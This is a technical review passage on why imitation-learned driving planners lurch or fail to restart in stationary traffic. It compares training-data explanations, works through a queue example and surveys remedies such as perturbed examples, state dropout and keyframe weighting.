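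The main limitation for the car in the queue is that the planner always receives the car's true state. PlanTF's losses show that it corrects real deviations poorly, but we can't infer from them how it would respond to a false speed.

Canevaro and colleagues also tested the planners in unfamiliar places, using drone recordings of four German cities and San Francisco with many more pedestrians and cyclists than nuPlan. Without added noise, PlanTF's score fell to 34, Diffusion Planner's to 37, PDM-Closed's to 48 and CaRL's to 73. In nearly half the scenarios, PlanTF covered less than a fifth of the distance the human drove. The recorded human driving scored 91, but only after the researchers relaxed several limits that had penalised safe driving in crowded streets.

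Their scores are evidence against their conclusion that noise and an unfamiliar city together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects. At the highest level of slow noise, PlanTF loses 11 points in the new cities, about a third of its score there, but 42 points on Val14, or half its score. Diffusion Planner also loses less in the new cities, in points and as a percentage. A likely reason is that noise can't do much further harm in scenarios where a planner already fails.

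### Exact human trajectories through a controller

Even without added noise, a car doesn't follow its planned trajectory exactly. Cheng and colleagues measured the effect of this by replacing the planner's output with the human driver's recorded trajectory. The simulated car either followed the recording perfectly or used nuPlan's standard tracking controller, which balances staying close to the plan against keeping control inputs small. They also trained their own controller by reinforcement learning.

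| How the car follows the human's trajectory | Ordinary scenarios | Hard scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly | 96.6 | 91.6 |
| With nuPlan's controller | 94.0 | 86.0 |
| With the trained controller | 96.3 | 91.7 |

A planner that predicted the human's trajectory perfectly would still lose 2.6 points on ordinary scenarios and 5.7 on hard ones. The trained controller recovers nearly all of these points, so the loss comes from the standard controller, not the recorded trajectories.

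This test leaves out the planner's own feedback, because the recorded trajectory stays the same wherever the car is. It measures only the small deviations from which a real planner would have to continue. Some planners handle such deviations badly. Deng, Sekikawa and colleagues report in *Ego-Trajectory Augmentation on Bird's-Eye View Representation Space for Improving Vehicle Planner* that camera-based planners are also vulnerable when the car's starting position is off to one side.

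The controller can also affect how much a planner's errors grow. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (Seo, 2026) analyses robots whose controllers pull them towards a target position, like a spring with a damper. Position errors increase with a stiffer spring and decrease with more damping. If two systems use different controller settings, a lower error on held-out data therefore doesn't guarantee better performance. The same probably applies to a car, although Seo's result assumes that errors are independent from step to step, and a planner's errors often aren't.

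### Feedback or causal confusion?

De Haan and colleagues attribute some failures of imitation learning to causal confusion. Spencer and colleagues argue that feedback also explains these failures, as when a car brakes by mistake and then keeps braking.

One analysis divides imitation learning problems into three levels of difficulty. In the easiest, the network can represent the expert's behaviour exactly, and enough data removes the errors that feedback could enlarge. In the hardest, the network can't represent that behaviour exactly, and its mistakes lead to situations the expert never visits. The cost can then grow as $\varepsilon T^2$ unless an expert helps during training.

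In the case between these two, which they call "Goldilocks" and suspect is common in practice, the network is still imperfect but the expert visits every situation at least occasionally. Let $C$ be the largest ratio, across all situations, of how often the planner visits a situation to how often the expert does. With $u=1$, the extra cost is at most the smaller of $CT\varepsilon$ and $T^2\varepsilon$. If a planner spends 5% of its time half a metre off-centre and human drivers spend 0.1% of theirs there, $C$ is at least 50. With 150 steps ($T=150$) and an error rate of one in a thousand ($\varepsilon=0.001$), a $C$ of 50 lowers the limit from 22.5 wrong steps to 7.5. By this account, the share of straight driving matters less than whether the recordings include the positions the planner drifts into.

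Spencer and colleagues got good results with plain behaviour cloning on standard tasks. With only 25 expert recordings, for example, a simulated hopping robot scored 3,258 against the expert's 3,554. They conclude that these tasks are too easy to show the growing errors seen on real robots. Their conclusion undermines earlier claims based on such tasks, but it doesn't explain what causes the failures on the road.

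In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) later studied what happens when the expert knows something the learner can't see. They use a game with five levers, only one of which is correct. The expert knows which one, but the learner sees only unreliable feedback after each pull. In some versions of the game, a learner trained by behaviour cloning picks a lever at random and keeps pulling it, so it is still right only a fifth of the time after 2,000 pulls.

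Suppose the expert picks the correct lever 95% of the time and the feedback is right 80% of the time. The expert is then 76 times as likely to pull lever A if A is correct as if lever B is, while negative feedback is only 4 times as likely if A is wrong as if A is correct. A learner that pulls A at random and gets negative feedback would cut the odds of A over B to a quarter if it treated the pull as its own. If it treats the pull as the expert's, it instead raises those odds by a factor of 19 (76 ÷ 4).

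In driving, the hidden information might be a pedestrian whom the human saw and the cameras missed. The human's braking is then good evidence of a reason to brake, but the planner has learned to treat its own mistaken braking as equally good evidence. So the failure needs both missing information and feedback. Swamy and colleagues found that training on the learner's own actions, as DAgger does, lets it use its history correctly. In their robot control tasks, behaviour cloning did worse when given the history, much as PlanTF did when given the car's past motion.

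The two explanations are therefore more compatible than the dispute makes them seem. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) explains the same failures causally, treating the misleading correlation between past and present actions as the effect of a hidden cause. Guo and colleagues disagree with Spencer and colleagues about what causes the failures, but still describe asking an expert during operation as the general, if expensive, remedy.

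Feedback can explain why the error from a false speed reading continues past the first wrong plan, though it doesn't cause that first plan. If a false reading of 0.2 m/s makes a stationary car pull away at 1 m/s², the car really is travelling at 0.2 m/s a fifth of a second later. Even a perfect speedometer would then show 0.2 m/s, the same reading that made the car pull away.

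## Sudden braking and acceleration in stationary traffic

The best-documented fault of imitation planners at standstill is that the car stops and doesn't move off again, rather than lurching. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) calls this the inertia problem and reports how often it happened. The networks in the study are small by present standards, but the researchers varied both the amount of training data and the random seed, so the results help to show how far data alone determines what a stopped car does.

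### Failure to restart in the NoCrash tests

The networks learned to steer, accelerate and brake from one camera image, the car's speed and a route command. They imitated a program in the CARLA simulator that drove at 35 km/h on straights and about 15 km/h in turns, never changed lane, and stopped when the car in front was closer than 5 m. In the NoCrash test, a network had to reach a destination within a time limit and without a collision, on streets that were empty, moderately busy or crowded. A failed drive counted as inertia if the car stood still with no throttle for at least 8 seconds before the time ran out.

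Codevilla and colleagues blame the car's failure to speed up on the link between low speed and no acceleration in the training data. When the car is slow, the network applies no throttle, so the car stays slow.

They trained on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving and found that inertia failures became more common as the data grew. In most tests, 10 hours gave the best results. Their breakdown of how the drives ended shows that the rise in inertia failures was very uneven. The table gives the share of drives that ran out of time, a category that includes inertia failures.

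| Test conditions | Empty streets, 10 h | Empty streets, 100 h | Regular traffic, 10 h | Regular traffic, 100 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training town and weather | 1.3% | 2.3% | 0.3% | 3.0% |
| New weather | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| New town | 12.7% | 7.7% | 12.0% | 10.3% |
| New town and new weather | 4.0% | 42.0% | 6.0% | 28.0% |

A change in the skew can't explain the jump from 4% to 42%, because a hundred hours from the same town and program contain roughly the same proportion of waiting as ten hours do. Codevilla and colleagues suggest that the variety of the data grows more slowly than the number of common examples. More data may also let a network fit the link between low speed and no throttle more closely, which would matter most where the images are least familiar. But timeouts fell in the new town when the weather was familiar. The 100-hour network had not simply become more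 cautious, since in the new town with new weather it crossed 78% of traffic lights on red, against 64% for the 10-hour network.

Two networks, S1 and S2, were trained on the same data and differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples. In crowded streets, S1 used more throttle and tended to run into the back of other cars. S2 completed more drives but timed out more often, because it stopped a lot even when there was no danger.

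### Partial cures for inertia

Codevilla and colleagues reduced the problem by also training the network to predict the car's speed from the camera image. The part of the network that processes images then has to learn visual cues to speed, such as free road ahead or the state of a traffic light, and the controls depend less on the speed input. Some cars still got stuck, but in the new town with new weather, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, though only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic.

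Cultrera, Becattini and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving*, argue that speed prediction leads to many collisions, probably because it overcompensates for inertia. They don't compare one network with and without it, so this remains a conjecture. Their own method trains the first stage of the network to say whether the car should stop for a light, a pedestrian or another vehicle, and passes that information to a second stage that drives. In the training town and weather, a version without the first stage failed through inertia in 17% of drives on empty streets, 9% in regular traffic and 16% in dense traffic. The full network failed this way in 1%, 1% and 6%. (The inertia rates they give for new weather can't be right as shares of all drives, since each is exactly double the share that timed out.)

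Both versions learned from the same recordings, so the difference in results came from the training objective and the network's structure. When Cultrera and colleagues removed only the stop/go objective, the success rate in regular traffic fell from 90% to 56%. But the method needs a label for why the driver stopped, which the simulator's scripted driver supplies and recordings of human drivers do not.

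They also found that some apparent inertia comes from errors in perception. They inspected 50 drives in which the car was stuck at a traffic light and found the training images that most resembled the part of the scene the network was attending to. When the light was green, the closest matches contained a red light in 56% of cases and a pedestrian crossing in 18%. A network that mistakes green for red would wait even if it had learned nothing false about speed. The resemblance doesn't prove that this mistake kept the car waiting, but it means counting motionless cars overstates how often the speed shortcut is the cause.

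In traffic, the movement of other cars can prompt a stopped planner to start again. Cultrera and colleagues offer this as the reason inertia was worst on empty streets, where the traffic light is the only cue. The car in our queue has a vehicle directly ahead of it, so it should be less likely to fail to restart than a car at an empty junction.

Fixing inertia can make a car start moving too readily. In *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021) counted both failures in CARLA. They counted a drive as a case of inertia if the car was almost stationary for at least the last 15 seconds.

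| Planner, in the training town | Stuck | Hit another car |
|---|---|---|
| Constant speed | 0% | 71% |
| Deep Imitative Model | 40% | 25% |
| Causal Imitative Model | 6% | 14% |
| The same, with a simpler image encoder | 77% | 4% |

The Causal Imitative Model sets the car's target speed from a compressed representation of the surrounding traffic. It selects 2 of 128 features as likely causes of the driver's speed, and both describe nearby cars, mainly those in front. The model got stuck less often and hit fewer cars than the Deep Imitative Model. Selecting likely causes contributed little to this improvement, since a version that used all 128 features failed in 22% of drives instead of 20%. The way the encoder separated the features mattered far more.

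Inertia explains why a car fails to pull away, but it can't by itself explain lurching, because a planner that plans no movement at any low speed wouldn't react to small fluctuations in its speed input. The two faults may still have a common origin. If a planner has learned that stopped cars stay stopped and moving cars keep moving, its plan has to switch from staying still to driving somewhere between standstill and walking pace.

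### The queue, worked through

The following example is illustrative. Nobody has measured its probabilities on a real planner.

Suppose a speed estimate comes from comparing two positions a tenth of a second apart, each of which is off by 2 cm (one standard deviation), independently of the other. The speed error is then

$$\sigma_v=\frac{\sqrt{2}\times 0.02}{0.1}\approx 0.28\ \text{m/s}$$

Suppose also that the planner has learned from its data how likely a waiting car is to depart. At a speed reading of 0 the chance is 5%, and it rises in a straight line to 90% at 0.4 m/s. A departing car covers 20 m in 8 seconds and a waiting car covers nothing. If the planner outputs the average of the two futures, the end of its plan is at

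$$p(v)=20\left(0.05+\frac{0.85}{0.4}\,v\right)=1+42.5\,v$$

The sensitivity is 42.5 m per m/s, about five times the 8-metre yardstick. A false reading of 0.28 m/s moves the end of the plan from 1 m to 13 m, whereas holding that speed would move it only 2.3 m. A planner that instead picked the more likely future would plan no movement for readings up to 0.21 m/s, and then its plan would jump to 20 m.

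The most doubtful assumption is the 90% probability that the car is pulling away. A car passes through 0.4 m/s twice at every stop, once while slowing down and once while pulling away, so from the speed alone a departure is about as likely as a halt. The 90% is justified only if the planner's input also shows that the car has just been standing, for example through its past positions. With 50% instead, the sensitivity falls to 22.5 m per m/s, which is still nearly three times the yardstick.

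Whether the error grows once the car moves depends on how far the sensitivity exceeds the yardstick. If the car carries out its plan at constant acceleration, a plan that ends at $p$ after $T$ seconds needs an acceleration of $2(p-vT)/T^2$. Each extra metre per second of real speed therefore raises the planned acceleration by

$$\frac{2\,(S-T)}{T^2}$$

where $S$ is the sensitivity. At $S=T=8$ this is zero, and the car just keeps whatever small speed it has. Below 8, a small speed dies away. At 42.5 it is 1.08 per second, and a small disturbance in speed nearly triples every second.

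Suppose the brake holds the car whenever the plan covers less than 3 m. With a correct reading of 0, the plan covers 1 m and the car stays still. If a single reading is wrong by 0.28 m/s, the car accelerates at 0.34 m/s² for a tenth of a second and reaches 0.03 m/s, which a passenger would hardly notice. The next correct reading produces a plan of 2.4 m, so the brake holds again. Such errors also tend to cancel, because a position that is 2 cm too far forward makes one speed reading too high and the next too low.

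An error that lasts half a second is worse. When the reading is correct again, the car really is moving at 0.17 m/s, and the plan covers 8 m. The car keeps accelerating, and 0.7 seconds later it passes 0.4 m/s and the plan covers 18 m. If the chance of departing stays at 90%, the car reaches 1 m/s after another 1.5 seconds, having moved 1.4 m towards the car in front, which never left. To stop within 25 cm, it must brake at 2 m/s², over four times as hard as it accelerated. Braking this hard is the right response to the closing gap, and the mistake was the plan made three seconds earlier. After the car stops, the next lasting error can start the cycle again.

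### The ego car's speed or the lead car's?

The position noise in the example could apply to either the ego vehicle or the car in front. For the ego vehicle it is a pessimistic assumption, because a stopped car's wheels don't turn, and good odometry can use that to keep the speed reading near zero. A planner that calculates its own speed from map positions lacks this protection. The planner also has no wheel sensor on the car in front, so it must infer that car's speed from a series of estimated positions, which a tracker smooths. Averaging over a full second would cut the 0.28 m/s speed error to 0.03 m/s if the position errors were independent, but the errors that make the car lurch drift slowly and pass through the smoothing.

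In the *EMPERROR* experiments, errors in detecting other road users were enough to make the planner lurch in stationary traffic. nuPlan's tracks of other vehicles are cleaner than a live tracker's, so training on them may also hide the problem.

*Online and Predictive Warning System for Forced Lane Changes using Risk Maps* (2023) describes a planner that doesn't learn from data. It reports that the planner's recommended speed fluctuates slightly because of noise in the velocities of the ego vehicle and the other vehicles, and that this noise grows over the prediction time.

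In a car with good wheel odometry, an error in the lead car's tracked speed is a more likely trigger than an error in the ego car's measured speed. A strong response to the lead car's speed is also harder to fault, because human drivers get ready to follow when the car in front really starts to move. Once the ego car is rolling, its true speed reinforces the mistaken plan, whichever error came first.

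### The case for the straight-ahead explanation

The explanation has some merit if "straight-ahead driving" means uneventful driving in general, because training on such driving rewards a planner for copying the car's current motion. Codevilla and colleagues also found that more recordings of the same kind can make driving worse. Their scripted driver held a constant 35 km/h on straights, so driving straight and keeping speed mostly occur together in their data.

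The straight-driving explanation is appealing partly because nuScenes commands also label waiting cars "straight". Someone who blames trouble at standstill on too much straight driving may therefore be blaming too many examples of stationary cars. That is a different hypothesis, and balancing left turns, right turns and straight driving would not test it.

### The case against it

Taken literally, the straight-ahead explanation is about steering, but this fault is about speed, and cars are usually pointed straight ahead both when they wait in a queue and when they pull away. Suppose designers replaced half of the cruising in a dataset with turns at the same speeds and left every queue unchanged. The dataset would contain the same number of waits and departures at each speed reading, so there is no reason to expect the planner's learned chance of departing at 0.2 m/s to change. Turns could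 still have an indirect effect by forcing the network to use the map and cameras more, but that would need separate evidence.

Extra waiting data can even make a planner less sensitive to speed readings. Suppose each wait lasts 30 seconds and gives 300 recorded moments at 10 Hz. The car then pulls away at 0.625 m/s², covering 20 m in 8 seconds and giving only 16 moments for each 1 m/s of speed gained. If the recorded speeds are exact, any reading above zero after a wait means that the car is leaving, so a very steep response fits the data best. If the recordings contain the same 0.28 m/s noise as the live sensors, most readings of 0.4 m/s come from cars that are standing still. The chance of departure is then 9% at that reading and 2% at zero, and the average sensitivity between the two readings is about 3.4 m per m/s, less than half the yardstick.

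Halving the length of the waits in this example raises the sensitivity to about 6.1, so removing stationary examples would make the planner react more strongly to a false reading. The numbers depend on the invented noise and waiting time, but the direction does not, because the more often a small reading has turned out to mean nothing, the less weight the planner should give it. Clean recordings are a more likely cause of the overreaction here than skewed ones.

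Planners trained on identical data also behave differently. S1 and S2 differed only in their seed. Cultrera and colleagues changed how often the car got stuck by changing the training objective. Cheng and colleagues made PlanTF's plan less sensitive in one scene by randomly hiding the car's own motion during training. Codevilla and colleagues found that a small eight-layer network learned little from their full dataset beyond the moments when the driver was stopped at traffic lights, while a larger network learned to drive. These results show that the data alone does not determine the outcome. The skew may still be one of several conditions for the fault, since none of these experiments changed it.

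Wang and colleagues balanced FlowDrive's training data by the shape and length of the human trajectories, but the planner's raw trajectories are sometimes jerky, so they smooth them. They don't report how jerky the trajectories would have been without balancing, so balancing may have reduced the jerkiness.

Planners that don't learn by imitation can also accelerate and brake suddenly. In simulations for *Hybrid Imitation-Learning Motion Planner for Urban Driving* (2024), a standard optimisation-based planner accelerated abruptly, then braked suddenly when it met the car ahead. A hybrid that started from a neural network's trajectory drove more smoothly. Skewed training data can't have caused the standard planner's sudden acceleration. The two kinds of planner may behave this way for different reasons, but the behaviour alone is poor evidence of a fault in the training data.

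A stopped car can also stay still despite a wrong speed reading. *Feasibility of Local Trajectory Planning for Level-2+ Semi-autonomous Driving without Absolute Localization* (2023) simulated a car that stops behind a truck and a sedan blocking both lanes, with errors in its measured speed and yaw rate. The planned speed was negative while the car was stationary, probably because the errors affected the plan, but the car stayed in place. The stopping distance was fixed in advance, so the planner did not have to infer from a speed reading whether the vehicles ahead were moving off.

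### Too few departures

A rival explanation, more relevant to stationary traffic, is that the training data contains too few transitions from stop to go. Each wait in a queue, however long, gives the planner only one example of when to move off. With few examples, the planner may not learn that the gap ahead opens before its own speed rises, and may rely on its speed instead.

Zhou, Peeta and colleagues (2024) come closest to testing whether the training data explains this behaviour, in *Implications of stop-and-go traffic on training learning-based car-following control*. They studied controllers that only follow the car in front, and asked whether the training data must include stop-and-go traffic. Their theory and simulations show that including it improves the control learned by behaviour cloning in conditions absent from the training data. A controller trained by reinforcement learning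 (trial and error) could handle other traffic after training only behind cars at constant speed.

A simple following rule shows why the imitator needs the variety. Let $g$ be the gap to the car in front, $v$ the follower's speed and $\Delta v$ how much faster the front car is moving. Suppose the human driver accelerates by

$$a=k_1\,(g-g_0-hv)+k_2\,\Delta v$$

where $g_0$ is the gap at standstill and $h$ the extra gap in seconds of travel. Behind a car at constant speed, the follower settles at $g=g_0+hv$ with $\Delta v=0$ and $a=0$. Every choice of $k_1$ and $k_2$ then fits the recordings perfectly, including values that would make the car leap forward when the gap grows by a few centimetres. Stop-and-go traffic makes the gap and the speed difference vary, and with enough such variation only the driver's own $k_1$ and $k_2$ still fit.

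This rule covers only driving in one lane, so turns don't affect whether the response is well determined. That supports the rival explanation over the straight-ahead one. But Zhou and colleagues measured how well controllers generalise, and a controller can generalise badly without overreacting to noise near zero speed. A shortage of departures from standstill also explains a failure to restart more naturally than a false start.

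The company comma.ai, which sells a driver-assistance system, reports in *openpilot 0.11* that its earlier models did not reliably drive at reasonable speeds on the highway. It attributes this to their training simulator, which could show only small deviations in speed and so gave few examples of speeding up or slowing down to a suitable speed. A new simulator, a neural network trained on 2.5 million minutes of driving video, removed that limit. The new model is much more confident at choosing a speed, including from a standstill on an empty highway. However, the driving plans that the model imitates also changed with this series of releases, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the missing examples, and an empty highway is much easier to handle than a queue of traffic.

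Giving transitions more weight in training requires no new recordings. *Aero-VPA*, which describes a drone controller, does this in one of its training recipes by giving extra weight to moments when the action changes, an idea from later work by Wen and colleagues. For a car, this would favour the moments when a queue starts or stops moving. Like resampling, it also changes the odds of departure, and could make a planner quicker to pull away for bad reasons as well as good ones.

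### Reports from the road

No published experiment seems to test either explanation by changing the mix of driving in the training data and measuring the planner's response to small speed errors at standstill. Reports from the road aren't enough to test them, because they describe what a car did but not its inputs or training data.

In the largest inquiry into sudden braking, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) spent four years investigating "phantom braking" on highways in about 695,000 Teslas. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Tesla's data partly matched its move from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021, which suggests that perception was at least part of the problem. NHTSA found no collisions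 and closed the case without action, but it did not rule out a defect.

A second inquiry, NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), lists six crashes in which a Tesla drove into a junction against a red light. At least some of the incidents appeared to follow a complete stop. NHTSA does not name a cause. Several incidents occurred at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla later took action. Random speed noise would not concentrate incidents at one junction, so something about that scene is a more plausible trigger.

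Complaints about comfort are even less informative. Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v14 disappoints with hallucinations, brake stabbing, and speeding* uses "brake stabbing" for a fault in a later version but doesn't explain what causes it. The description closest to the lurch is in the forum post *basic autopilot in heavy traffic*, by a Tesla owner in Atlanta whose car accelerates too hard whenever the car ahead moves, then brakes too hard a second later. The car ahead has moved in this account, so the fault would be an overly strong response rather than a false start. It is also unclear from the post whether an imitation planner was driving.

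### An experiment that could decide

The experiment would train one network design on several mixes of driving data, varying the share of turns and the share of departures from a standstill independently. nuPlan is large enough to supply the extra examples from unused recordings, so none would need to be repeated. Each mix would be the same size, with the added examples replacing cruising on straight roads. A turn should be defined as a real change of heading along the path, so that stationary cars count as neither turning nor driving straight.

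The designers should add each extra departure together with the wait that preceded it. If they added only the departures, the training data would contain more departures per second of waiting, and the changed odds could make the planner more sensitive even if it had learned better cues. With the waits included, the two explanations lead to different predictions about how the planner responds to a false speed near zero.

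| Training set | Surplus of straight driving is the cause | Shortage of departures is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded | baseline | baseline |
| Twice the turns | weaker response | no change |
| Twice the departures, with their waits | no change | weaker response |
| Twice both | weaker response | weaker response |

A fifth set would keep the departures as recorded and halve the length of the waits. The response should weaken if the surplus of stationary cars causes the fault, and strengthen if that surplus protects the planner, as in the noisy-recording example.

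To measure this overreaction, the researchers would take recorded moments from queues not used in training, where the human driver remained stationary for at least the next 8 seconds. They would raise the ego speed from 0 to 0.5 m/s in steps of 0.05 m/s, keeping everything else fixed, then do the same with the lead car's speed. The small steps would reveal any sudden jump in the plan from one future to another. For planners that receive past motion, one version of the test should change only the newest reading, and another the whole history consistently. The results should include the planned position after 2 seconds as well as 8, because nuPlan's controller uses only the first 2 seconds of the plan.

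Every mix needs several training runs. Codevilla and colleagues trained one design twelve times and reported that success could change by up to 42% in the tests with other road users, so comparing a single pair of networks could easily give the wrong answer. If the sensitivity varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 m per m/s, five runs for each of the four mixes in the table would give the estimated effect of doubling the turns a standard error of about 2.2 m per m/s. That is precise enough to detect a fall from 42 to 30 m per m/s, but not one from 10 to 8.

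The final step is to let each planner drive in simulated queues with realistic, slowly varying speed errors. The researchers would count false starts and hard braking, and time how long the car takes to follow when the queue moves. Without the timing, a planner with the inertia problem would score best, because a car that stays stopped makes no false starts and never brakes hard.

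## What reduces the sensitivity, and what it costs

Engineers can try remedies without knowing what causes the overreaction, and researchers have tested many. Most of these remedies were meant to stop a car from drifting off course or copying its own past motion. A planner that improves in those ways may still react just as strongly to a false speed reading, so it matters what each test measured.

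### Perturbed training examples

In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a planner at Waymo on about 60 days of recorded human driving. In one test, they started the car off-centre on the approach to a curve, in 20 variations. A network trained only on the recordings never got back to its lane.

To teach its planner to recover from errors, ChauffeurNet moved the midpoint of a recorded path by up to half a metre in each direction, turned the car there by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path from the original start, through the moved point, to the original end. These perturbed examples counted a tenth as much as real ones in training, so that the planner would not learn to swerve. With them, the planner recovered in 10 of 20 tests, the ones that started at lower speeds. Versions that also gave more weight to penalties for collisions and leaving the road recovered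 in all 20.

The complete planner had a larger open-loop error than the network that never recovered. The method also requires redrawing the scene from a new position, which is easy with a map and boxes for vehicles but hard with camera images.

Bansal and colleagues took two further steps against skewed data. During training, they randomly rotated the input picture by up to 25 degrees to avoid a bias towards driving along the picture's vertical axis. They also removed recordings in which the car stood still for a long time. They did not test either step separately. As in the example with noisy recordings, removing long waits could make a planner more sensitive to small speed errors.

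Cheng and colleagues tested the parts of this method separately in PlanTF. The table shows scores in nuPlan's closed-loop test with replayed traffic. In the last column, the planner learns from a computed path back to the human's trajectory instead of from that trajectory.

| What the planner receives | No perturbation | Car shifted | Shifted and re-centred | With a computed return path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
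| Position and heading | 71.9 | 74.3 | 86.0 | 81.4 |
| The same plus speed and acceleration | 80.7 | 79.9 | 81.8 | 82.1 |
| All motion inputs, randomly hidden in training | 77.3 | 77.7 | 86.5 | 83.0 |
| Past motion | 65.8 | n/a | n/a | 65.1 |

Re-centring matters because without it the planner can ignore the shift. Suppose the designers shift the car half a metre to the left but keep the old coordinates. The car's own position input changes, but the lane and the human's trajectory keep their old coordinates, so the planner can fit the example by ignoring the position input. When the planner drives, that input is always zero, and the same drift appears as a lane centre half a metre to the right, which the planner has never had to deal with. If the designers re-centre the scene on the shifted car, the lane centre and the human's trajectory both move half a metre to the right, and the planner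 can fit the example only by using the lane's position and steering towards it.

The computed return path lowered the score in two of the three versions where its effect can be isolated. Cheng and colleagues suspect that such paths don't resemble human driving and that the car's controller can correct small deviations by itself.

These perturbations mostly concern position, while the fault in the queue concerns speed. A designer could add noise to the speed input in the same way and keep the human's trajectory as the answer. Suppose the planner would otherwise jump from a plan of 0 m to one of $D$ metres at some speed, and that true speeds are spread evenly around that point. If the added noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and training uses squared error, the best-fitting response is a smooth curve with a steepest slope of

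$$\frac{D}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

For a 20 m jump, noise of 0.2 m/s gives a slope of 40 m per m/s. Reducing the slope to the benchmark of 8 m per m/s takes noise of about 1 m/s, and the planner then can't reliably tell a stopped car from one rolling at walking pace. If the planner is trained with absolute error, the noise doesn't smooth the response at all, because the best answer is the median, which still jumps from 0 to 20 m at the same speed.

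### Hiding the car's motion

Bansal and colleagues also hid the car's past motion in half of the training examples. Otherwise, they explain, a planner may learn to stop at a stop sign only if the car is already slowing down, and so never stop when it drives the car itself.

PlanTF applies the same idea to the car's current motion, using what Cheng and colleagues call a state dropout encoder. The encoder turns speed, acceleration and steering angle into one vector each. During training, it drops each of these vectors with a probability of 0.75, but always keeps position and heading. An attention layer then merges the remaining vectors into a single description of the car by computing a weighted combination of them. The encoder drops no vectors when the planner is driving.

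If the three vectors drop out independently, the planner receives none of them in 42% of training examples and all three in only 1.6%. It therefore has to learn to plan from the scene, but on the road it receives all three, which rarely happened in training.

The encoder raised the closed-loop score from 83.2 to 86.5 with replayed traffic and from 74.8 to 80.6 with reactive traffic, but the open-loop score fell from 88.6 to 87.1. Driving improved as the dropout rate rose, with scores of 81.7 at a rate of 0.25, 83.7 at 0.5 and 86.5 at 0.75. The no-dropout baseline for these rates is doubtful because its three scores are identical to those listed elsewhere for dropout without perturbation.

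The smaller gradients that Cheng and colleagues found in a left turn are direct evidence of lower sensitivity, but they come from a single scene in which the car was not at a standstill. Dropout does not guarantee the same result elsewhere, because training still rewards the planner for using the speed as fully as before whenever it is visible. A planner with enough capacity could therefore learn one response for when the speed is hidden and another, as steep as it would be without dropout, for when the speed is visible.

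*CCIL* (Guo, Jing and colleagues, 2023) removes the car's motion from the planner's input, leaving the map, other road users and a goal. Even without a speed input, coordinates centred on the car would reveal its motion, because if a crosswalk is 1 m nearer than in the last frame, the car has moved 1 m. *CCIL* therefore places the origin at the car's position plus random noise of about 2 m, drawn separately for each past frame, and points one axis at the goal instead of along the car's heading. An optimiser then turns the network's output into a smooth path that starts from the car's actual motion.

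The variants were tested in 25-second simulated drives on a dataset from Lyft. Harsh acceleration is the share of time steps in which acceleration exceeded 3 m/s².

| Version | Drives with a collision | Drives over 2 m off the human's path | Harsh acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past positions included | 20.3% | 19.2% | 0.6% |
| Past positions, hidden half the time in training | 14.1% | 5.0% | 0.6% |
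| No ego state, exact origin | 7.1% | 2.9% | 0.9% |
| No ego state, blurred origin | 3.3% | 0.6% | 4.3% |
| The same, without the optimiser | 3.8% | 2.1% | 89.1% |

Removing the motion input worked much better than hiding it half the time, but the network's plan no longer starts from the car's actual speed, which causes the problem shown in the last column. Suppose the same scene fits a car doing 8 m/s and one doing 10 m/s, and the plan starts at 9 m/s. To follow the plan exactly, either car would have to change speed by 1 m/s in the first tenth of a second. That is an acceleration or braking of 10 m/s², about as hard as an emergency stop. Spread over 2 seconds, the same correction takes only 0.5 m/s².

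The optimiser does this spreading, but it needs the measured speed, so a false reading can still affect the ride. Engineers can now calculate and limit the response, though, because it comes from a fixed formula instead of a trained network. Guo, Jing and colleagues also argue that their planner can't learn to keep the car stopped merely because the car is slow, but they did not count failures to restart.

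### Weighting the moments when the driver changes action

Long stretches of unchanged driving reward a planner for repeating its last action. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021) counter this in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* by giving more weight to the moments when repetition fails. They first train a small network to predict each action from the previous actions alone. Its squared error is large where the driver does something new, such as pressing the accelerator when a light turns green. They then train the planner on the original recordings, weighting each moment more heavily the larger this error is. In the driving tests, every moment above a chosen error percentile gets the same large weight. The extra step takes less than 15 minutes.

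Suppose the driver changes action in 0.5% of moments, and a policy that repeats the last action has an error of 1 there and 0 elsewhere. Its average error is 0.005. A policy that reads the scene but has an error of 0.02 everywhere loses to it, although it would drive far better. If each change counts five times, the average error of the repeating policy rises to

$$\frac{5\times 0.005}{1+4\times 0.005}\approx 0.025$$

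and the policy that reads the scene wins.

Wen and colleagues tested the method on the most crowded NoCrash routes in CARLA. The table shows the share of drives completed, with and without the car's speed as an input.

| Training method | With speed | Without speed |
|---|---|---|
| Latest image only | 42.7% | 9.2% |
| Image history | 33.0% | 25.7% |
| Image history, past randomly hidden | 34.0% | 25.3% |
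| Image history, balanced by type of action | 20.3% | 14.7% |
| Image history, changes weighted | 43.4% | 36.8% |

Weighting the changes raised the history version's score by about ten points in both columns. With speed available, that version still only matched a network that sees a single image, so the method mainly removed the harm from adding history.

The fourth row is relevant to the straight-ahead explanation. Wen and colleagues grouped the expert's actions into categories and gave rare categories more weight, much as resampling by manoeuvre does, and the success rate fell by a third or more. Giving more weight to moments when the expert's action changed raised the success rate on the same recordings. The test measured completed drives in a simulator, not sensitivity, but the result gives little support to balancing turns as a general cure.

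With this method, the planner fits ordinary moments slightly less well, and it sometimes failed to keep its lane when the weight was too high. Wen and colleagues also warn that the small network can't predict noise, so it could wrongly mark noisy moments in the recordings as changes. They did not see this happen, but the recordings in CARLA come from a program, and human pedal inputs are noisier.

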